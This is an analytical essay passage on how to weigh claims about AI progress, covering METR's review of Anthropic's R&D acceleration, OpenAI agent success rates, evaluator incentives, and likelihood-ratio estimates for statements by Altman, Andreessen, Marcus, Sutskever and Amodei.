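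Staff gave by far the highest estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about themselves, the company wouldn't move 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and some work can't start until other work is finished.

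OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) complete research tasks that would take people a given time. Fitting METR's curve to the two published bands gives a rough estimate of the agents' time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
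| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fit treats the tasks in the two bands as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours. With these values, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than recent estimates from METR's tasks. The 80 per cent horizon barely changed, because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. The 80 per cent result is less certain, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands.

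Naam estimates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too high, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as an insider. Dividing by ten to correct for this still leaves the OpenAI forecast more than three times too high. Naam also chose the 80 per cent level, where OpenAI's progress looks slowest. Someone who picked 50 per cent could describe the same agents as improving very quickly. With either level, a manager still wouldn't know how reliable an agent has to be before it saves more time than it takes to supervise.

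Results also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work the agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and that more activity doesn't establish that science is progressing faster.

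In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a survey answer, but weaker than it would be if the researchers had been spending their own money.

### What the evaluators stand to gain

Evaluators are interested parties too. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but companies give it free access to their models, so it has a reason not to offend them. It also has a reason to report alarming progress, because that makes its work look more urgent to donors. Staff also move between evaluators and companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and in 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models.

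Other evaluators have the opposite incentive. François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize, also run Ndea, a laboratory pursuing a different approach to AI, so they benefit from a test that is hard for language models. They nevertheless published Astra's score of 99.9 per cent.

METR has also criticized Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR kept its access after these criticisms, which is some evidence that it can be frank with Anthropic,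 though this can't show what METR might have left out.

The more serious limit on METR's independence was Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed, so readers can be fairly confident that the published conclusions are METR's own, but they have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

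Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its own pace. McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it would also be convenient if the details were embarrassing. METR's report, which found rapid progress, came out 13 days before Anthropic sold its shares.

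A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could test METR's judgement, and the same confidentiality terms would keep the details from rivals. Anthropic would have no say in what the evaluator concluded or whether it published. McCandlish has instead promised Anthropic's own analysis. If that agrees with METR's, it will add little, because both will rest on the same internal data.

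## Four claims about AI scaling weighed

A listener who can't see a company's internal data can still weigh a claim about it by asking five questions. What exactly does the speaker claim? Would they say it even if it were false? How did their earlier claims turn out? What did they lose by saying it? What do outside measurements show?

The first four answers help the listener estimate a likelihood ratio. Measurements are separate evidence. Later measurements may show that the speaker was right, but they don't change how informative the statement was. The probabilities below are guesses at what a careful listener could have estimated at the time. Each example starts from a credence of 50 per cent to make the results comparable.

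### Sam Altman: "there is no wall"

In early November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the report, in which one employee said that Orion might be no better than earlier models at programming. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of hopes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

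The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Readers disagreed about what he meant. Platformer took the post as an answer to the press reports. Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, says he was replying to Gary Marcus, who had just claimed events had proved him right. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, reads the post as a prediction that AI will keep advancing to superhuman ability and beyond.

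Bloomberg's and Booth's articles show how little the two sides' statements overlapped.

| Meaning of "scaling continues" | Press reports | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Training error still falls with computing power | No direct evidence | Anthropic saw no departure from scaling laws; Amodei would bet on them but wasn't certain |
| Measured capabilities still rise | New models were better, but by less than their makers had hoped | Altman promised "very good releases" that year |
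| AI is economically useful | Small gains might not justify the cost of larger models | Altman expected the next breakthrough to be agents |
| Human-level AI will arrive by a given date | The setbacks raised doubts about reaching it | Altman and Amodei had said it might be only several years away |

Most of the reports were about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of text. Altman's post fits any row of the table. The most natural reading of the post is that measured capabilities would keep rising about as fast as before, by whatever method.

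He might well have posted the denial even if he doubted it, because a slowdown would have alarmed investors and staff. But he could also have stayed silent, as OpenAI did when reporters asked for comment. Suppose the probability that he would post a denial was 0.60 if capabilities were going to keep rising at the same pace, and 0.45 if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, and a listener who starts with 50 per cent credence in that continued pace moves to 57 per cent. The 0.45 is a guess, however. If it were 0.30, the listener would move to 67 per cent, and if it were 0.60, the listener would stay at 50.

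Altman's record was mixed. In May he had told staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship, and some who tested it disagreed. But he had backed scaling when, by his account, others in the field considered it "heretical", and scaling had worked up to GPT-4. He risked almost nothing by posting, since he gave no date or test that could prove him wrong.

The press reports were stronger evidence for their narrower claim. Employees who leak bad news about their own company risk their jobs. Bloomberg cited two people on Orion, three on Gemini and two on Opus. A listener might reasonably think such reports five times as likely if pre-training was disappointing the companies as if it wasn't, which would raise a credence of 50 per cent to 83 per cent. The factor of five is also a guess, and it shouldn't grow much with the number of outlets, because the same employees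 may have spoken to several of them.

"Disappointing" also depends on what people had hoped for. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that people he had spoken to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be writing doctoral theses already. He also said that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and that another step of that size might need a million chips, more than any known cluster contained. Orion was therefore probably a smaller step, so even a perfectly reliable scaling law would have predicted a smaller gain.

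OpenAI announced o3 about five weeks after the post. Like the earlier o1, o3 received extra training in solving problems step by step and could spend longer on each answer. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, a name that suggests OpenAI didn't consider it a full step forward. Capabilities kept rising on Epoch AI's index. Altman was right about capabilities, and the reporters seem to have been right about pre-training. Anyone who took his post as a denial that Orion had disappointed was misled.

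### Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz on slowing gains

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI, so listeners gave special attention to their doubts about its progress. On a podcast released on 5 November 2024, Andreessen said that six models had caught up with OpenAI's and were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Horowitz said improvement had "really slowed down", as Observer (2024) reports.

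Horowitz's evidence was that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by less than earlier models had improved on their predecessors. But GPT-4 had been on sale for 20 months, so he was interpreting public information, not revealing what his firm had learned privately. Bloomberg's sources used the same improvement as the high standard that Orion had failed to meet. Andreessen's evidence is also ambiguous. Six companies can reach the leader's level because progress has stopped, or because good methods have spread while everyone keeps improving.

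In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus presented Andreessen's remarks as a confession, saying he had "started to spill the beans". The remarks would be a statement against interest if Andreessen's firm lost money when people believed them. The firm did own shares in companies that build large models. Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, say it had funded several, including OpenAI and xAI, and it had also led an investment in the French company Mistral.

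The firm had other interests, though. Earlier in 2024 it had set aside $2.25 billion for AI applications and infrastructure. Companies that build applications buy access to models, so they benefit if models become cheap and interchangeable. Andreessen had made a similar point at another event, where he compared the market for language models to "selling rice", according to Forward Future. A slowdown could also help Mistral, which had less money than the leaders and needed time to catch up. In June the two partners had discussed how small start-ups could compete with the computing power of the largest companies in a16z's *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024).

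Suppose belief in a slowdown cut the value of the firm's stakes in model makers by 20 per cent and raised the value of its other AI stakes by 5 per cent. The firm would gain overall if the second group was worth more than four times as much as the first. Outsiders don't know the proportions. A venture firm also buys shares, and talk of a slowdown may lower the prices it pays.

If the partners' remarks had been against their interest, they might have made them with probability 0.40 when progress was slowing and only 0.04 when it wasn't. That ratio of 10 would raise a listener's credence in a slowdown from 50 to 91 per cent. If their interests were mixed, 0.20 is a more sensible guess for the second probability, which lowers the ratio to 2 and the credence to 67 per cent. Nearly all the difference comes from the partners' portfolio, which the listener can't inspect.

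The partners risked little by making these remarks, because they gave no date by which anyone could check them. Andreessen's later comments don't help much either. The description of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) says that both enthusiasts and doomers overestimate how fast change will come, because eight billion people make the world messy. That concerns how quickly people adopt AI, not how capable it becomes. On capabilities, the index's later rise shows that the ceiling of 2024 either didn't exist or didn't last. The comparison with rice has held up better, since prices are now a very small fraction of their 2024 level, although Anthropic's revenue shows that a seller can still grow very fast in such a market.

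### Gary Marcus on diminishing returns

In the same November 2024 article, Marcus wrote that large language models had "reached a point of diminishing returns". Taken literally, this is true even if scaling laws hold perfectly, because under those laws each tenfold increase in computing power removes less error than the one before.

He meant something stronger, since he told Booth that companies had made predictions from what they thought were mathematical laws, "and the systems are not meeting them". Anthropic's spokesperson told Booth the opposite. Neither supplied data. They may also have meant different things, because a model can match the predicted training error and still disappoint its users.

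Marcus's best argument, which doesn't depend on leaks, is that a language model works from the statistics of language, without an explicit representation of facts or explicit tools for reasoning about them. More data and computing power should therefore not stop it from inventing things. Readers can assess this argument without trusting him, and three months later he could point to apparently invented numbers in a report by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool. But the argument implies that errors will persist, not that progress will stop. A model that makes half as many errors each year will still make some, even as it becomes more useful.

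He seems likely to have announced a wall even if there wasn't one. He had published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus in 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, and had declared diminishing returns in April 2024 too. He admitted to Booth that he hadn't known when the wall would come and that "we did get some more progress" in between. Suppose he would make the announcement with probability 0.98 if progress was slowing and 0.90 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, so a listener who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that progress was slowing would move to 52 per cent. Even if 0.90 is far too high and the true figure is 0.50, the listener would move only to 66 per cent.

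That ratio applies only to Marcus's own testimony. His article also cited Andreessen's remarks and The Information's report on Orion, which a listener should weigh separately and count only once.

Marcus's scepticism did hurt him at first. In an essay for Fortune (2025), he quotes Altman asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and LeCun joking that driver-assisted cars weren't hitting walls either. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus says the campaign nearly ended his career. If so, that is good evidence that he was sincere in 2022, though we have only his word for how close it came. Later, he stood to gain from scepticism. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* describes him as the founder of two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. In 2025, a note under Marcus's *Scaling is over, the bubble may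 be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* said he was looking for investors in more reliable alternatives.

In November 2024, Marcus correctly predicted price wars, but he was wrong that they would keep revenue low. He was also wrong when he told Booth that progress seemed "stuck". In February 2025, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, he compared the absence of GPT-5 to Sherlock Holmes's dog that didn't bark. OpenAI had strong reason to release GPT-5, so its absence was some evidence of trouble. But only 23 months had passed since GPT-4, compared with the 33 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-5 arrived 29 months after GPT-4, though it relied partly on step-by-step reasoning and not on size alone.

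That February, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus conceded that the 2022 essay hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research would work, but judged the essay "bang on" in most other respects. He argued that reasoning models proved his point that the field would need new techniques. In May 2026, Marcus (2026) went further and called the essay's substance "100% correct". He said it had never been about AI's upper limits, only about whether scaling pure language models would lead to AGI. He also counted Claude Code as a "neurosymbolic" hybrid because it uses tools such as code interpreters.

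His claim is hard to judge because the meaning of "scaling" has changed. In November 2024 he defined it as adding data and computing power "without making fundamental architectural changes". Hu and Tong describe o1 as a model like GPT-4 with another round of training on top, plus more computing power when it answers. That arguably counts as scaling by his own definition, and it worked. If every added technique or tool counts as evidence against scaling, hardly any successful product could have proved him wrong.

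He can fairly reply that some people did believe size alone would be enough, and he can point to a T-shirt reading "scale is all you need". His claim has held up well as a forecast that laboratories would have to add something to pre-training, but it failed as a reason in late 2024 to expect measured progress to halt.

### Ilya Sutskever on the limits of pre-training

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever told Hu and Tong that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Marcus had been saying much the same thing for years, but Sutskever had changed his mind. He co-founded OpenAI, where he was one of the best-known advocates of making models larger. When he spoke to them, he was running Safe Superintelligence, a new laboratory working on an alternative that he declined to describe.

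His claim was narrower than Marcus's. He denied that scaling pre-training still brought gains, but he recommended another kind of scaling, saying that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Marcus later listed him among the people who had come to share his view, but he agreed with Marcus only about pre-training.

Sutskever had a clear stake. Booth notes that Sutskever's company had less money and computing power than its rivals, so a breakdown in scaling would help it compete. A founder in that position has to explain to investors why the company with the most computing power won't win. But he could have pitched safety instead, since the company's name and purpose were about safety. He was also contradicting the belief that had made him famous, which experts seldom do on weak evidence.

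Suppose the founder would have described a plateau in AI scaling with probability 0.60 if there was one and 0.20 if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so his claim raises a listener's credence from 50 to 75 per cent. If founding the company made him twice as likely to claim a plateau that didn't exist, the 0.20 becomes 0.40 and the credence rises only to 60 per cent. Nobody outside his circle can say whether 0.20 or 0.40 is the better guess.

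He probably knew less about Orion than his history suggests. His new company launched in June, and OpenAI finished Orion's first round of training in September. He had seen earlier training runs from the inside, but he had most likely heard about this one from others, as the journalists had.

Other people made similar claims that month. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a conference that "we've hit a wall on pre-training", according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. His company sold specially prepared training data, which laboratories need more of when free internet text stops helping. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, had less to gain. He told Booth that good data was scarce in areas such as mathematics, but that each tenfold increase in scale had always required new ideas and progress needn't slow overall. Centre for Future Generations' *No,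 deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* made the similar point that pre-training is only one part of developing a model.

These claims about pre-training don't cancel Altman's claim about capabilities, because a ratio applies only to the claim for which the listener estimated it. A listener who multiplied Altman's ratio of 1.33 by one-third to allow for Sutskever would end up doubting that capabilities would keep rising, though Sutskever hadn't said they would stop.

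LeCun's case shows why the date of a statement matters. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes him saying that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI. In early 2025 he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta was spending heavily on language models. He later left to build a company around world models, so saying the same thing now would help him raise money. That company can't explain why he first held the view, although his attachment to his own research programme might. He also wasn't contradicting his earlier joke about walls, because language models are only one use of deep learning.

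### Researchers with unlisted company ties

Sutskever's company is well known, so listeners can ask whether it influenced him, but readers of an academic paper may not know about its authors' business ties. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the article didn't disclose that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs.

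The article gained a note in October 2024 saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it still didn't name the companies. Casper and colleagues call this a failure to meet ethical standards and a "red flag", because new rules might affect those companies. They compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

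The complaint about disclosure is sound, since naming a company takes one line and lets readers judge. The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Someone who sincerely wants good evidence and someone who wants delay will use many of the same words, so the resemblance is little evidence of which one is speaking. Twelve authors who weren't on the list of undisclosed ties also signed the same argument.

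The article's readers also didn't have to take much on trust, because whether strong policies need strong evidence is a matter of argument. Casper and colleagues argue directly against that requirement. They say waiting for proof can prevent governments from collecting the evidence they lack. They also object that the article's proposed milestones are too vague, and that an existing database of AI risks already seems to meet one of them.

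Ignoring everyone with such ties would leave few academic experts. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of the academic computer scientists sampled had at some point taken money from or worked for large technology companies. Selection may also explain part of the gap between companies and universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Barfield that people optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies pursuing them.

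### Amodei's call to slow down

It seemed clear which way self-interest would bias the four claims about scaling. Dario Amodei's call of 12 September 2026 is harder to weigh, because people disagree about whether it helped or hurt him. He wrote that laboratories should "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI", since people might lose control of increasingly powerful systems. Anthropic went public 67 days later.

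One charge is that such warnings are marketing. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Barfield in 2025 that companies needed their large investments to pay off. He paraphrased their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves everyone else dependent on them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a different commercial motive. Spending billions on a race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch, and if every laboratory slowed down together, each could spend less without losing its place.

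Others suspected an attempt to protect the leading companies. Asianet Newsable (2026) quotes Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, who supported independent testing but opposed limits that established laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the campaign a "ninja move" that could serve both safety and business. But he warned that coordination might make compliance more expensive and give open-source AI an advantage, which would not fit well with a plan to protect Anthropic.

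The fall in AI share prices after Amodei's warning makes it harder to call the warning an advertisement, but doesn't show that it cost him money. Several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 per cent after he spoke, and the chipmaker Broadcom lost 4.8 per cent on the following Monday. Investors evidently thought that a slowdown was possible and would hurt the sector. But the losses fell on other companies' shareholders. Anthropic had no public share price, and Gene Munster, an investor who thought the market had overreacted, still expected the company to have a "blockbuster" offering. The falls would have cost Amodei money only if they reduced what investors later paid for Anthropic, and nobody can observe what they would have paid without his essay.

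Another reply is that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says its authors were warning about the technology years before these companies existed. They add that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against scaling up AI. They argue that an executive's motives can show how far to trust the executive but not how a very intelligent machine would behave.

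That is right about the danger, and the early warnings rule out the idea that AI companies invented it for publicity. But the authors have some stake of their own, because they have a book to sell and long-standing reputations as early warners. Their reply also doesn't explain Amodei's timing, since an executive can choose to mention a real danger when doing so helps him.

The third reply is that most technology companies play the danger down. In December 2024, Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reviewed public statements by the heads of the largest companies and found that only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven. If frightening people were good business, more companies would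 presumably do it. The pattern held in September 2026, when Huang sided with President Trump against a slowdown and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the debate hadn't changed his outlook.

But Nvidia and Broadcom supply chips to many laboratories and would lose from any slowdown, while a leading laboratory might gain from limits that hold back its rivals. So Huang's silence about danger shows Nvidia's commercial interests but not Anthropic's.

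Obsolete also found that Altman and Amodei had become more cheerful as their companies grew. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how good the future could be, at about the time Anthropic was reportedly raising billions, according to Platformer. If optimism attracted capital, his warning weeks before a far larger sale went against his interest. The sequence also fits the explanation that his interest had changed, because by 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders and had more to protect.

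Anthropic risked less by making the call than it might seem. Munster compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200, and thought that competition would prevent even that. Offering to slow down if everyone else does carries little risk when nobody expects everyone else to agree. If, to use invented figures, agreement would cost Anthropic $20 billion and had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the expected cost was $1 billion, which a good reputation with regulators and customers might repay. Anthropic released a new model ten days later, which suggests that the call hadn't yet constrained it. Admitting outside evaluators was riskier, because they could publish conclusions that Anthropic disliked.

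Amodei made two factual claims, that AI capabilities were rising quickly and that the rise was dangerous. His call for a slowdown is better evidence for the first. A company whose models had stalled would have had little progress to slow down, although it might have welcomed a respectable excuse for stalling. Suppose he would have made the call with probability 0.30 if progress was fast and 0.10 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so a listener who thought fast progress was 50 per cent likely moves to 75 per cent. METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also supports the first claim, and is based on much more than his word.

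He would probably have said the same thing about the danger whether or not he was right, since he had worried about it for years. If the probability of his saying it is 0.24 when the danger is serious enough to justify a slowdown and 0.16 when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5, and a listener who started at 50 per cent ends at 60 per cent. This result depends mainly on a guess about how closely his fears follow the evidence, which can't be determined from his shares or Broadcom's.
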